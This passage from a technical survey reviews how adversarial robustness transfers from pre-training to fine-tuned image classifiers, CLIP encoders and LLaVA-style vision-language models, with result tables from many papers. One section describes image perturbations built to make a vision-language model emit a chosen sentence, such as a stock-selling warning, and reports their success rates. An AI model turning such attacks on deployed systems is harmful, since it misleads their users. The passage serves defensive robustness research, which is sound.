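| λ = 0.001 | 86.2% | 4.7% |
| λ = 0.0025 | 81.9% | 15.4% |
| λ = 0.005 | 79.4% | 17.6% |
| λ = 0.1 | 73.4% | 18.6% |
| Fixed extractor, no fine-tuning | 72.1% | 17.7% |

With λ at 0.005, clean accuracy was about 7 points higher than with the fixed extractor, and robust accuracy was almost the same. Going further reduced robustness quickly.

The penalty works, which is somewhat surprising because it compares features only on clean images. An extractor could match the old features on every clean image and still become much more sensitive to small changes to those images. This evidently did not happen to any great extent in this experiment, but the penalty does not rule it out.

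### Clean accuracy as a separate benefit

In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) asked whether adversarial pre-training improves clean accuracy on the target task. They trained ResNets on ImageNet with various ℓ2 budgets and adapted them to 12 image classification tasks using clean images. For each task, they compared the best robust network with the best ordinary one, averaging over ten runs.

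| Target task | Linear probing: ordinary / robust | Full fine-tuning: ordinary / robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% / 95.5% | 97.7% / 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% / 81.2% | 86.2% / 89.2% |
| Aircraft models | 38.5% / 44.2% | 86.2% / 86.3% |
| Caltech-256 | 82.9% / 85.2% | 86.5% / 87.9% |
| Pets | 91.9% / 92.1% | 94.4% / 94.4% |

With linear probing, the robust network was at least as accurate as the standard one on all 12 tasks, even though robust networks are less accurate on ImageNet. After full fine-tuning, the largest gain was about 3 points, and several tasks had no clear difference.

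All these figures are for clean images, so they don't show that the adapted networks could withstand an attack. Salman and colleagues make this distinction when they compare their work with that of Shafahi and colleagues.

The two studies also seem to disagree about clean accuracy, since Shafahi and colleagues found that robust extractors lowered it. One likely reason is that they used stronger attacks in pre-training. Their ℓ∞ budget of 5/255 on 224 by 224 images allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 7.6. Salman and colleagues chose the best budget for each task, which was an ℓ2 length of 3 for CIFAR-10, 1 for CIFAR-100 and about a tenth as much for most other tasks. Linear probes on ordinary extractors also reached 90.5% on CIFAR-10 in the Shafahi study but only 81.3% in the Salman study, so the 14-point gain that Salman and colleagues found may depend partly on a weak baseline.

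Salman and colleagues suggest that the best perturbation budget depends on how fine the relevant details are. If a small patch of pixels distinguishes two aircraft, pre-training against large perturbations makes the extractor insensitive to it. To test this, they shrank all target images to 32 by 32 pixels to remove fine detail, then enlarged them again. Accuracy on the other tasks then varied with the budget much as it did on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They describe this evidence as supportive but not conclusive.

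### Fragile features from ordinary pre-training

Pre-training might pass on fragility as well as robustness. In *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021) compared networks pre-trained on ImageNet with networks trained on the target task from random weights, using no adversarial training for either. The seven target tasks included Alphabet, a set of noisy letter images they created. They give the attack budget as 0.5, presumably half of one colour level out of 255, since networks without adversarial training could not have withstood anything much larger. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, under 10 steps of PGD and under AutoAttack, in that order.

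| Target task | From random weights | Pre-trained, then fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.4% / 57.3% / 18.6% | 95.5% / 1.3% / 0.4% |
| Alphabet | 100% / 99.9% / 99.7% | 99.9% / 2.9% / 0% |
| Pets | 60.6% / 40.2% / 5.6% | 89.8% / 15.7% / 1.0% |
| Flowers | 61.3% / 56.0% / 3.5% | 92.0% / 27.9% / 11.4% |

Under PGD, the pre-trained network was less robust on all seven tasks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this holds for every attack they tried, but under AutoAttack the pre-trained network was more robust on Flowers, and both networks had close to zero robustness on Pets. PGD was evidently too weak to measure the robustness of networks trained from random weights. Under AutoAttack, large gaps remain only on CIFAR-10 and Alphabet, where pre-training also barely improved clean accuracy.

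Zhang and colleagues found more direct evidence that the networks inherited their weaknesses. They computed universal perturbations, single patterns that cause a network to misclassify most images, for the original ImageNet network. When they added these patterns to target images, the fine-tuned networks lost much of their accuracy, while networks trained from random weights were barely affected. The fine-tuned networks must have kept some of the features that the patterns exploit.

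Zhang and colleagues also measured how steeply the features change around an image, with a measure closely related to Nern and colleagues' sensitivity score. On Alphabet images, the measure was 367.4 for an extractor trained on ImageNet and 32.9 for one trained on Alphabet. Part of this difference could come from the scale of the features. But across the seven tasks, fine-tuned networks generally lost a larger share of their accuracy under attack when the target images were less like ImageNet.

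The same paper compares adversarial training at each stage, using a single small architecture, ResNet-18. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD at the same tiny budget.

| Stage with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | Pets | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 95.5% / 1.3% | 89.8% / 15.7% | 81.3% / 18.6% |
| Pre-training only | 95.8% / 66.1% | 86.0% / 75.4% | 61.9% / 45.5% |
| Fine-tuning only | 80.7% / 74.5% | 40.3% / 31.6% | 70.4% / 44.0% |
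| Both | 90.9% / 86.9% | 71.5% / 64.5% | 65.4% / 59.0% |

Adversarial pre-training alone raised robust accuracy considerably, even after full fine-tuning on clean images. On Pets, it did better on both measures than adversarial training at both stages. This agrees with Shafahi and colleagues' finding that training on attacked target images helps less when there are few of them. AutoAttack would probably lower these figures, and the ranking might not hold at a perturbation size of 8/255.

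Zhang and colleagues improved on these results by combining adversarial pre-training with a fine-tuning penalty on how steeply the features change with the input. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at 95.6%, while accuracy under PGD rose to 88.6%. Unlike Shafahi and colleagues' penalty, theirs directly limits how far an attack can move the features. It also lets the features of clean images change as much as the new task requires.

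### Robustness to noise, blur and weather

Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, reported that networks lose their robustness when fully fine-tuned for CIFAR-10. They tested 15 kinds of image damage, grouped into noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions such as compression. The experiments included no adversarial attacks, though people sometimes cite such results as evidence about adversarial robustness.

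They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with two versions that had seen artificially altered images during pre-training, using methods called ANT and DeepAugment with AugMix. They also included a small Swin Transformer, a different architecture, with ordinary pre-training. After full fine-tuning, the damage reduced each network's performance by the following shares:

| Network | ImageNet, before fine-tuning | CIFAR-10 | Object detection | Segmentation |
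|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 17.3% | 5.4% | 26.5% | 24.4% |
| ResNet-50 with ANT | 15.8% | 7.0% | 23.6% | 23.6% |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 9.1% | 6.7% | 21.8% | 21.4% |
| Swin Transformer | 15.1% | 7.3% | 18.1% | 15.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the ordinary ResNet-50 lost the smallest share, so the special pre-training had no lasting benefit there. Some benefit remained in object detection, which locates objects in an image, and in segmentation, which labels every pixel. The Swin Transformer did best on both tasks without special pre-training. Yamada and Otani suggest that fine-tuning can overwrite robustness stored in the weights but cannot remove robustness that comes from the architecture.

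More of the robustness carried over when the extractor stayed fixed. In object detection with a fixed extractor, the ordinary ResNet-50 lost 36.1% of its performance under noise, while the version with DeepAugment and AugMix lost 16.4%.

Yamada and Otani also fine-tuned four of the adversarially trained ResNet-50s published by Salman and colleagues, again testing them only on damaged images. They conclude that adversarial pre-training does not help robustness carry over, because the network that withstood damage best on ImageNet did worst after fine-tuning. On object detection, however, all four lost a smaller share of their performance than the ordinary ResNet-50 did (20.8% to 24.4%, compared with 26.5%). Networks trained with larger budgets performed worse on clean images, so a smaller relative loss does not necessarily mean better detection on damaged ones.

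### Training only a few of the weights

Fine-tuning all of a large network takes a lot of compute, so many users keep most of the weights fixed. They may insert small trainable modules called adapters, learn compact corrections to the weight matrices (LoRA), or train only the constant terms in each layer (bias tuning). *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, by Hua, Gu and colleagues, compared such methods with linear probing and full fine-tuning. All the methods used images from the target task, attacked with a budget of 8/255.

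With an ordinary ImageNet network as the starting point, no method that trained only a few weights reached 20% robust accuracy on Caltech-256. Linear probing stayed below 5% on both Caltech-256 and CIFAR-10. A linear head can only reweight the features it receives, and small modules seem to have too little influence to make a sensitive feature extractor robust. Full fine-tuning did better because it could change the extractor.

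Hua and colleagues repeated the tests with CLIP, which was trained on a much larger collection of captioned images, and found it no more robust than the ordinary ImageNet network. A robust network trained on ImageNet alone did far better than either.

Methods that train only a few weights often did better than full fine-tuning when they started from the robust network. To explain this, Hua and colleagues compared adversarial fine-tuning with fine-tuning on clean images. For a Swin Transformer on Caltech-256, 99% of the robust accuracy after full fine-tuning depended on training on attacked images from the target task. For linear probing the figure was 13%, so most of its robustness came from pre-training. Full fine-tuning had evidently destroyed most of the inherited robustness and then rebuilt it from the attacked images.

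### The starting weights of the head

Hua and colleagues suspected that the new head caused part of this loss. A head normally starts with random weights, so its early errors can push the extractor away from useful features before the head has learned anything. Their remedy, Robust Linear Initialization (RoLI), first trains only the head on attacked images and then fine-tunes from there. For full fine-tuning of the robust Swin Transformer, the results under 10 PGD steps at 8/255 were:

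| Target task | Random head: clean / robust | RoLI: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.0% / 59.1% | 94.2% / 60.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.4% / 35.6% | 76.3% / 37.4% |
| Caltech-256 | 77.4% / 49.1% | 83.8% / 55.4% |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 70.8% / 31.6% | 74.3% / 32.0% |
| Stanford Dogs | 65.9% / 24.8% | 91.6% / 45.6% |

RoLI raised robust accuracy by 6.2 points on average, but two thirds of this gain came from Stanford Dogs. That dataset consists of ImageNet photographs, so the network had already learned to recognise these breeds in pre-training. Training only the head gave 91.6% clean accuracy and 45.5% robust accuracy there, and full fine-tuning added almost nothing. For adapters, LoRA and bias tuning, the average gains in robust accuracy were between 0.5 and 2.2 points.

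A head trained on clean images gives part of the benefit with less computation. On Caltech-256, robust accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning was 52.9% with this head, 49.1% with a random head, and 55.4% with RoLI. On CIFAR-10, the clean-trained head made almost no difference.

The overall improvement held under AutoAttack, but inherited robustness depended closely on the attacks used in pre-training. When only the head was adversarially trained on Stanford Dogs, the network had 73.5% robust accuracy at 4/255 but 30.9% at 8/255. Hua and colleagues attribute the drop to the pre-training budget of 4/255.

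Generating attacks takes up most of the time in adversarial fine-tuning, and training fewer weights doesn't make generating them much faster. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports that single-step attacks are surprisingly stable and effective for fine-tuning, whether all the weights are trained or only a few.

### Raising the attack budget gradually

Most public networks were pre-trained without adversarial training. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) studied why adversarial fine-tuning often fails on such networks, even when it updates all the weights. With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on the target task rose from the first epoch. With adversarial fine-tuning against attacks of size 4/255, learning began only around epoch 10 on Caltech-256, around epoch 25 on Stanford Cars, and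 after epoch 30 on FGVC-Aircraft, a dataset of similar-looking aircraft. Networks that started learning later tended to perform worse at the end of training.

This may also help explain why Hendrycks and colleagues got so little robustness from ordinary pre-training, since they fine-tuned for only five epochs with a low learning rate.

Ngnawé and colleagues let the network learn the task before training it on full-strength attacks. They use clean images for the first 12 of 50 epochs, then raise the perturbation budget linearly until epoch 37 and keep it at its full value for the rest of training. When they switched directly from clean images to the full budget, accuracy usually collapsed and did not recover.

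They tested this schedule on six ordinary networks and five target tasks, and also applied adversarial fine-tuning to robust networks. The table shows results for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional architecture, with attacks at 4/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Pre-training and budget during fine-tuning | Aircraft | Caltech-256 | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, full budget throughout | 7.6% / 4.5% | 83.3% / 61.5% | 69.6% / 43.2% |
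| Ordinary, rising budget | 78.4% / 38.0% | 89.4% / 61.5% | 88.9% / 57.7% |
| CLIP, full budget throughout | 3.1% / 2.5% | 61.8% / 42.1% | 2.8% / 1.6% |
| CLIP, rising budget | 81.7% / 50.7% | 81.2% / 52.7% | 90.9% / 74.1% |
| Adversarial, full budget throughout | 78.3% / 62.0% | 85.2% / 67.1% | 86.1% / 68.4% |

The schedule worked in cases where adversarial fine-tuning without it had failed almost completely. It raised clean accuracy in all 30 combinations of network and task. At 8/255, it also raised robust accuracy in 28 of the 30. The gains in robust accuracy were less consistent at 4/255, where using the full budget throughout gave higher robust accuracy in 9 combinations.

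Adversarial pre-training still gave the highest robust accuracy on Aircraft and Caltech-256. On Cars, however, CLIP with a rising budget had higher clean accuracy and was 5.7 points more robust. Hua and colleagues had found CLIP to be a poor starting point, but they trained with the full budget throughout, which may have kept CLIP from doing much better. CLIP was also pre-trained on far more images than the adversarially pre-trained network, so the Cars result doesn't show which kind of pre-training works better with the same data. The robust accuracies were measured with a 10-step attack, and AutoAttack might lower them.

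## Comparisons across many pre-trained models and training at web scale

Comparing two pre-trained networks rarely shows what adversarial pre-training contributes, because the networks usually differ in architecture, size and training data too. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* reduces this problem by applying the same procedures to 40 pre-trained networks on six target tasks. These networks are fairly small, so evidence about scale comes from other studies, some of which used adversarial training on billions of captioned images from the web.

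### How the 40-network benchmark works

The 40 networks cover 19 architectures and have 5 to 90 million weights. Five had adversarial pre-training, all on ImageNet-1k, the standard collection of about 1.2 million photographs. The other 35 had ordinary pre-training, some on ImageNet-1k and others on larger collections, such as ImageNet-22k with about 14 million images or LAION-2B with two billion captioned images.

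The target tasks are to recognise aircraft, cars, flowers, pets, everyday objects and types of land use in satellite images. Their training sets are small, ranging from 1,020 to 6,922 images. The researchers adapted each network in three ways: full fine-tuning for 50 epochs, full fine-tuning for 5 epochs, and training only the head for 50 epochs. All three used images attacked with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

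With two losses, this makes 1,440 trained classifiers. Each was tested in five ways, giving 7,200 accuracy measurements. One test used clean images and another used images damaged by noise, blur, snow or compression. The other three used AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, an ℓ2 budget of 2 and an ℓ1 budget of 75. The classifiers had been trained against only the ℓ∞ attack.

### The two losses

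One loss is the cross-entropy on attacked images, as in the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. The other is TRADES:

L = CE( f(x), y ) + β · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) ).

CE is the cross-entropy on the clean image. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the predicted probabilities for the attacked image differ from those for the clean one. The benchmark sets β, the weight on the KL term, to 1.

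Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on a clean image and 0.6 after an attack. On a second image, it gives 0.6 both times. The standard loss is 0.51 for both images because it depends only on the attacked versions. The TRADES loss for the first image is 0.33 after rounding, with 0.11 from the clean prediction and 0.23 from the change. For the second image, it is 0.51, all from the clean prediction.

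TRADES did better overall after 50 epochs, and its advantage grew with network size. One plausible reason is that the first term of its loss lets the network learn the new task from clean images from the start.

### How the benchmark ranks networks

The sum score adds up a classifier's accuracy on five tests for each of the six datasets, so the maximum is 30. The highest score was 19.79, a mean accuracy of 66%. This mean includes accuracy on clean and damaged images, so robust accuracy alone may be well below it.

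The main ranking uses a Borda score instead. It covers 80 competitors, each a network trained with a given loss. In each of the 30 combinations of dataset and test, a competitor earns about one point for every other competitor it beats. The winner beat about 76 of the other 79 on average.

The sum score and the Borda score can rank classifiers differently. A classifier that was perfect on clean and damaged images but got nothing right under attack would have a sum score of 12. The Borda score depends more on attacks, since they make up three of the five tests and a classifier with even slight robustness ranks above one with none.

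### Which pre-training did best

| Adaptation | Highest-ranked network | Its mean accuracy | Best rank with adversarial pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, 50 epochs | ConvNeXt-Base, ordinary pre-training on ImageNet-22k | 66% | 9th |
| All weights, 5 epochs | ConvNeXt-Tiny, adversarial pre-training | 20% | 1st |
| Head only, 50 epochs | DeiT-Small, adversarial pre-training | 30% | 1st |

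After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, ordinary supervised pre-training on a large dataset worked best. When fine-tuning lasted only 5 epochs or was limited to the head, adversarially pre-trained networks ranked first, second and third. By sum score, they still ranked first in both cases, but ordinary networks ranked second after 5 epochs and second to fourth when only the head was trained. None of these sums exceeded 9.2, so the ordinary networks may have ranked this high mainly because of their performance on clean and damaged images.

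These results help resolve an apparent conflict with earlier work. A 2023 paper quoted by Ngnawé and colleagues claimed that "robust pre-training is indispensable to downstream robustness", and Hua and colleagues also argued for starting from a robust network. The benchmark supports this view when adaptation is limited. Training only the head leaves a sensitive feature extractor unchanged, and five epochs may be too few for learning to properly begin, given the delays Ngnawé and colleagues observed.

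Longer training raised the mean accuracy of the benchmark's overall winner from 19% after 5 epochs to 66% after 50. The winner trained with the full attack budget throughout, an approach that Ngnawé and colleagues found often fails. Its use of TRADES may have helped, as may the benchmark's separate tuning of the learning rates for the extractor and the head.

### Adversarial pre-training compared on the same data

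The ninth-place result understates the value of adversarial pre-training, because the adversarial pre-training used only ImageNet-1k. The benchmark also includes all five architectures with ordinary pre-training on the same data. The table gives mean accuracy after 50 epochs, using whichever loss worked better. The last column includes networks that were then trained on ImageNet-1k as well.

| Architecture | Adversarial, ImageNet-1k | Ordinary, ImageNet-1k | Ordinary, ImageNet-22k |
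|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | 55.4% | 54.7% | 66.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 49.0% | 52.0% | 55.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 39.3% | 29.6% | not tested |
| DeiT-Small | 44.0% | 28.0% | not tested |
| ViT-Base | 30.9% | 41.7% | 30.7% |

On equal data, adversarial pre-training did better for three of the five architectures, by as much as 16 points for DeiT-Small, but 11 points worse for ViT-Base. The effect of more data also depended on the architecture: it helped both ConvNeXt networks and hurt ViT-Base. Some of the variation may come from tuning, because every configuration had the same 140 minutes of computing time, which left time to test fewer settings on larger networks.

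The benchmark also recommends fine-tuning a robust network with a different loss from the one used to pre-train it, because this gave the best result on five of the six datasets. This is weak evidence, since five or more out of six would happen by chance about 11% of the time. Also, all five robust networks had been pre-trained with the standard adversarial loss, so switching always meant using TRADES, which did better in general.

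The results cover small training sets, networks of at most 90 million weights and artificial image changes. For larger networks, the benchmark paper cites *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) and reports that they are usually trained with the standard loss. Existing versions of TRADES must keep two passes through the network in memory.

### Larger models and datasets without adversarial training

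If more pre-training data helps a network become robust during fine-tuning, enough data might also make it robust without adversarial training. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They measured the attack success rate, the share of images that a model classified correctly at first but misclassified after a change.

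Across the models, ten times as much training data was associated with an attack success rate about 3.2 percentage points lower, and ten times as many weights was associated with a rate about 13.4 points lower. However, larger models also tend to have more training data. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the effect of ten times the data fell to 0.46 points, while the effect of ten times the weights was still 12.5 points. Going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images lowers the rate by about 13 points if model size is ignored, but by only 2 points if it is taken into account.

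The quality of the data also seemed to matter. The largest version of DINOv2, a model trained without labels on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest attack success rate, at 10.3%. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images had slightly higher rates. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of selecting the data.

None of this shows resistance to norm-bounded attacks. Zimmerli and colleagues used black-box attacks, which need no access to a model's weights or gradients, and they did not limit the size of the changes. They shifted colours, laid geometric patterns over the images, manipulated objects, added noise and blur, and tested artistic renditions of the same classes. Unlike the changes PGD makes, most of these are not tailored to a particular network's weak points.

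DINOv2, the model family that did best against visible changes, had practically no robustness to small worst-case changes. Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025), in *Robustness Tokens*, put linear heads on four sizes of the model and attacked them with 30 steps of PGD at 8/255. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 80.0–85.5% to at most 0.3% for every size.

Zimmerli and colleagues also fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on images covered with geometric patterns. The networks became robust to patterns of other shapes, sizes and orientations, but not to new colour schemes. Robustness to one kind of change may not carry over to another, even when the changes are large and visible.

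### How adversarial training improves with compute

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured what additional compute buys when all the training is adversarial. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million weights from random weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. For synthetic images of a given quality, one of their formulas for the loss is

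L(N, D) = A / N^α + B / D^β + E.

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. Better synthetic images lower both B and E.

The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of compute between network size and data. With good synthetic images, the best network size and the best dataset size grow at about the same rate, so with ten times the compute, both should be about three times larger. The previous record holder used too large a network and too little data. With the same compute, a network less than a third of that size scored about one point higher under AutoAttack.

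The largest network Bartoldson and colleagues trained reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 93.68% on clean images. They predicted that with further scaling, robust accuracy would rise slowly and level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. The record of 75.28% in Bunzel's 2026 comparison fits their prediction of slow gains.

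Part of the remaining gap comes from the test itself. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 tried to label the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best network. They judged that 727 of these, or about 7% of the whole test set, no longer clearly showed the original object. Some appeared to show an object from another class. If people could label all the other images correctly, their average accuracy would be about 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling.

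Three members of the research team are a small and unrepresentative group, but the result suggests that even the standard CIFAR-10 budget can change what people see when the attack targets a robust network. Excluding the 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.5%.

These scaling results come from one dataset, one family of architectures and training without adaptation. They cannot predict how well robustness carries over to other tasks, but they show why adversarial training on web-scale data might take a lot of compute.

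### Making CLIP robust after pre-training

CLIP provides a strict test of whether robustness carries over, because it can classify images from a new task without any training on that task. It has one encoder for images and another for text, and pre-training makes the features of matching images and captions similar. To classify an image, a user writes a sentence such as "a photo of a dog" for each class, and the model predicts the class whose sentence has features most similar to the image's. The text features are the rows of the head W. If such a classifier resists attacks on images from a new task, the robustness must come from earlier training.

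Many vision-language models, such as LLaVA, pass features from CLIP's image encoder to a language model, which describes the image or answers questions about it. A robust encoder might protect these tasks as well.

Two methods add robustness to an ordinary CLIP model through adversarial fine-tuning, usually on ImageNet. TeCoA, introduced by Mao and colleagues in 2023, trains the image encoder to match attacked images with the names of their classes. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) notes that this approach tends to overfit. *Robust CLIP* (2024) introduced the alternative, FARE, which uses no labels or text. If g₀ is the original image encoder and g the one being trained, FARE solves

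min over g of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖g(x + δ) − g₀(x)‖₂² ].

Shafahi and colleagues used a similar penalty to keep new features close to old ones, but FARE applies it to attacked images. Suppose the new encoder's features for every attacked version of an image are within distance r of the original encoder's features for the clean image. Its features for the clean image are then also within r, since δ can be zero. By the triangle inequality, an attack can move the new encoder's features by at most 2r. FARE therefore tends to lower the sensitivity score of Nern and colleagues. It also keeps the features compatible with a language model trained on the original encoder, so the encoder in LLaVA can be replaced without retraining the rest.

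Like other limits estimated with attacks, this one is not guaranteed, and it may not hold for images unlike those in the fine-tuning data.

### Adversarial training from the start of CLIP's pre-training

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) used adversarial training during pre-training itself. They altered each image to make the model match it with the wrong caption, and trained the image encoder to match the altered image with the right one. The data came from DataComp-1B, a web collection of about a billion captioned images, with machine-written captions added to the original ones.

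To reduce computation, training began on small images with two attack steps. This first stage used about 5.12 billion image samples. The second stage used 512 million samples at a larger size with three steps, and the third used 128 million at full size with four. The ℓ∞ budget was 4/255 in the first two stages and 8/255 in the last. Training took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips.

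The resulting model, ΔCLIP, kept most of its accuracy under strong attacks on datasets it had not been fine-tuned for. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy at 4/255 under two 100-step attacks. TeCoA and FARE were also trained at 4/255.

| Dataset | Ordinary CLIP | TeCoA | FARE | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% / 0% | 74.9% / 42.5% | 70.8% / 35.4% | 74.8% / 60.0% |
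| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% / 0% | 78.4% / 29.7% | 76.3% / 27.2% | 95.1% / 68.0% |
| Stanford Cars | 79.4% / 0% | 37.8% / 8.5% | 63.8% / 12.7% | 91.7% / 88.0% |
| Flowers | 78.2% / 0% | 38.4% / 12.4% | 58.0% / 12.2% | 77.0% / 66.8% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 61.4% / 0% | 22.5% / 6.5% | 18.2% / 11.1% | 37.8% / 5.0% |

TeCoA and FARE held up best on ImageNet, the dataset they were trained on. They held up much less well on cars and flowers, and Wang, Xie and colleagues suspect that both models overfitted to ImageNet. ΔCLIP was trained against attacks on far more varied images, which probably explains much of its advantage.

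The comparison does not isolate that effect. ΔCLIP is also a larger network that takes larger images than the TeCoA and FARE models, and its training used better captions and an extra captioning loss. A normally trained model with the same architecture and data would show how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. ΔCLIP was not trained on the Stanford Cars dataset, but its web data probably include many photographs of cars labelled with the car's model. EuroSAT may be further from typical web images, and ΔCLIP was less robust on it than both the TeCoA and FARE models.

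### Robustness in captioning and question answering

Wang, Xie and colleagues also connected the image encoders to LLaVA. In some versions they added adversarial instruction tuning, which trains the language model to answer correctly when an attack on the image pushes it toward a wrong answer. CIDEr scores measure how similar the captions are to ones written by people, and can exceed 100. The other two columns show accuracy on questions about images, and the TextVQA questions are about text in the images. Each cell gives results without an attack, then under attacks at 4/255 and 8/255.

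| Image encoder | COCO captions (CIDEr) | VQAv2 questions | TextVQA questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 121.7 / 4.4 / 2.6 | 71.5% / 0.3% / 0% | 37.0% / 0% / 0% |
| TeCoA | 94.0 / 41.1 / 25.0 | 61.8% / 31.3% / 22.4% | 19.5% / 10.5% / 5.1% |
| FARE | 106.8 / 52.8 / 30.4 | 66.4% / 30.5% / 20.7% | 26.2% / 10.2% / 4.2% |
| ΔCLIP | 120.1 / 100.1 / 76.4 | 74.8% / 59.6% / 41.1% | 42.7% / 29.8% / 17.7% |
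| ΔCLIP with adversarial instruction tuning at 8/255 | 108.6 / 95.4 / 81.3 | 69.5% / 61.0% / 52.4% | 38.2% / 32.4% / 22.5% |

Most of the robustness came from the image encoder, even though it had not been trained to answer questions. Adversarial instruction tuning helped mainly against the stronger attack and lowered performance on clean images.

The same tuning failed completely when it started from ordinary CLIP. Wang, Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that adversarial pre-training matters. But Ngnawé and colleagues fixed similar failures in image classifiers by gradually increasing the attack budget, which might have helped here too.

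Another test used attacks designed to make the model produce a particular sentence, such as a warning to sell stocks. With perturbations of up to 4/255, the attack always succeeded against ordinary CLIP and never against the robust encoders. At 16/255, it succeeded 65% of the time against FARE, 26.7% against TeCoA and 3.3% against ΔCLIP with the stronger instruction tuning. These rates come from only 60 attempts per model, with ten images for each of six sentences.

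A model that ignored the image would also resist this attack, so Wang, Xie and colleagues checked the captions each model produced at 4/255. The average CIDEr score was 65.2 with TeCoA and 80.4 with FARE, compared with 107.8 for ΔCLIP with the stronger tuning. TeCoA may therefore resist the attack partly by relying less on the image. At 16/255, some attacks on the tuned ΔCLIP models drew fragments of the target sentence in the image, suggesting that an attacker had to add something visible that resembled the desired output.

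### Fine-tuning with captions instead of class names

Training like ΔCLIP's is too expensive for most groups, and work on cheaper fine-tuning has continued. In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined FARE's loss with one that moves an attacked image's features toward its own caption and away from the most similar wrong caption in the batch. They used two GPUs to fine-tune CLIP on COCO, a collection of captioned images of everyday scenes, with ten-step attacks at 4/255. They also retrained TeCoA and FARE on COCO so that all the methods used the same images.

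The new method, DAFT, was slightly more robust than FARE. Across 11 classification datasets, average robust accuracy at 4/255 was 23.0% for DAFT, 21.6% for FARE and 16.5% for TeCoA. With the encoders in LLaVA and under the same attack, the average caption score was 32.7 for DAFT and 30.6 for FARE, and average accuracy on four sets of questions was 24.5% for DAFT and 23.6% for FARE. FARE did slightly better on clean images in all three comparisons.

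FARE's part of the loss alone gave almost as much robustness as both parts together. At a budget of 2/255, average robust accuracy in classification was 37.7% with FARE's part alone, 33.7% with the caption part alone and 38.9% with both. Replacing the captions with class names lowered the combined result to 26.5%, which suggests that class names are too narrow a target.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues did not compare DAFT with ΔCLIP, but both papers report results on ten of the same datasets, using similar attacks at 4/255 on 1,000 random images from each. ImageNet itself is not among the ten. Averaging the published figures gives:

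| Method | Data for adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | COCO | 35% | 13% |
| FARE | COCO | 55% | 18% |
| DAFT | COCO | 54% | 19% |
| TeCoA | ImageNet | 50% | 25% |
| FARE | ImageNet | 59% | 25% |
| ΔCLIP | DataComp-1B | 75% | 59% |

The choice of images for adversarial training made a larger difference than the choice between FARE and DAFT. On photographs of pets, for example, FARE's robust accuracy was 50.8% after training on ImageNet and 26.4% after training on COCO. The two papers differ in other training details too, so the comparison is approximate. ImageNet contains many breeds of dog, so training on it probably teaches the encoder to keep the relevant features steady under attack. This resembles the diversity condition of Watkins and colleagues, that robustness carries over only if the source tasks use the features that the target task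 needs.

All these methods trained against ℓ∞ attacks on images, and they protect against fewer kinds of attack than the tables may suggest. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarially trained CLIP models remain vulnerable to ℓ2 perturbations and to adversarial patches, which heavily alter one area of an image. An attacker can also change the text, and a robust image encoder does not protect against that. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) therefore also trains CLIP's text encoder against attacks, and uses a scaled-up version of FARE for the images.

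## Fine-tuning on data that contain a spurious correlation

A network can learn a shortcut during fine-tuning even if pre-training gave it good features for the task. Suppose someone fine-tunes it on 1,000 photographs of birds. In 950 of them the background matches the species, and in the other 50 it matches a different species. A rule that uses only the background has a training error of 5%. A large network can remove the remaining error by memorising the 50 exceptions, for instance by linking each label to an accidental detail of its photograph. Those details don't recur in new photographs, so the network still misclassifies new birds on the wrong background, despite its 100% training accuracy.

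This description fits the ResNet-50 that classified every Waterbirds training image correctly but had a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. The mechanism doesn't depend on how the extractor reacts to small perturbations, so adversarial pre-training doesn't rule it out.

### Why memorising can win over the core feature

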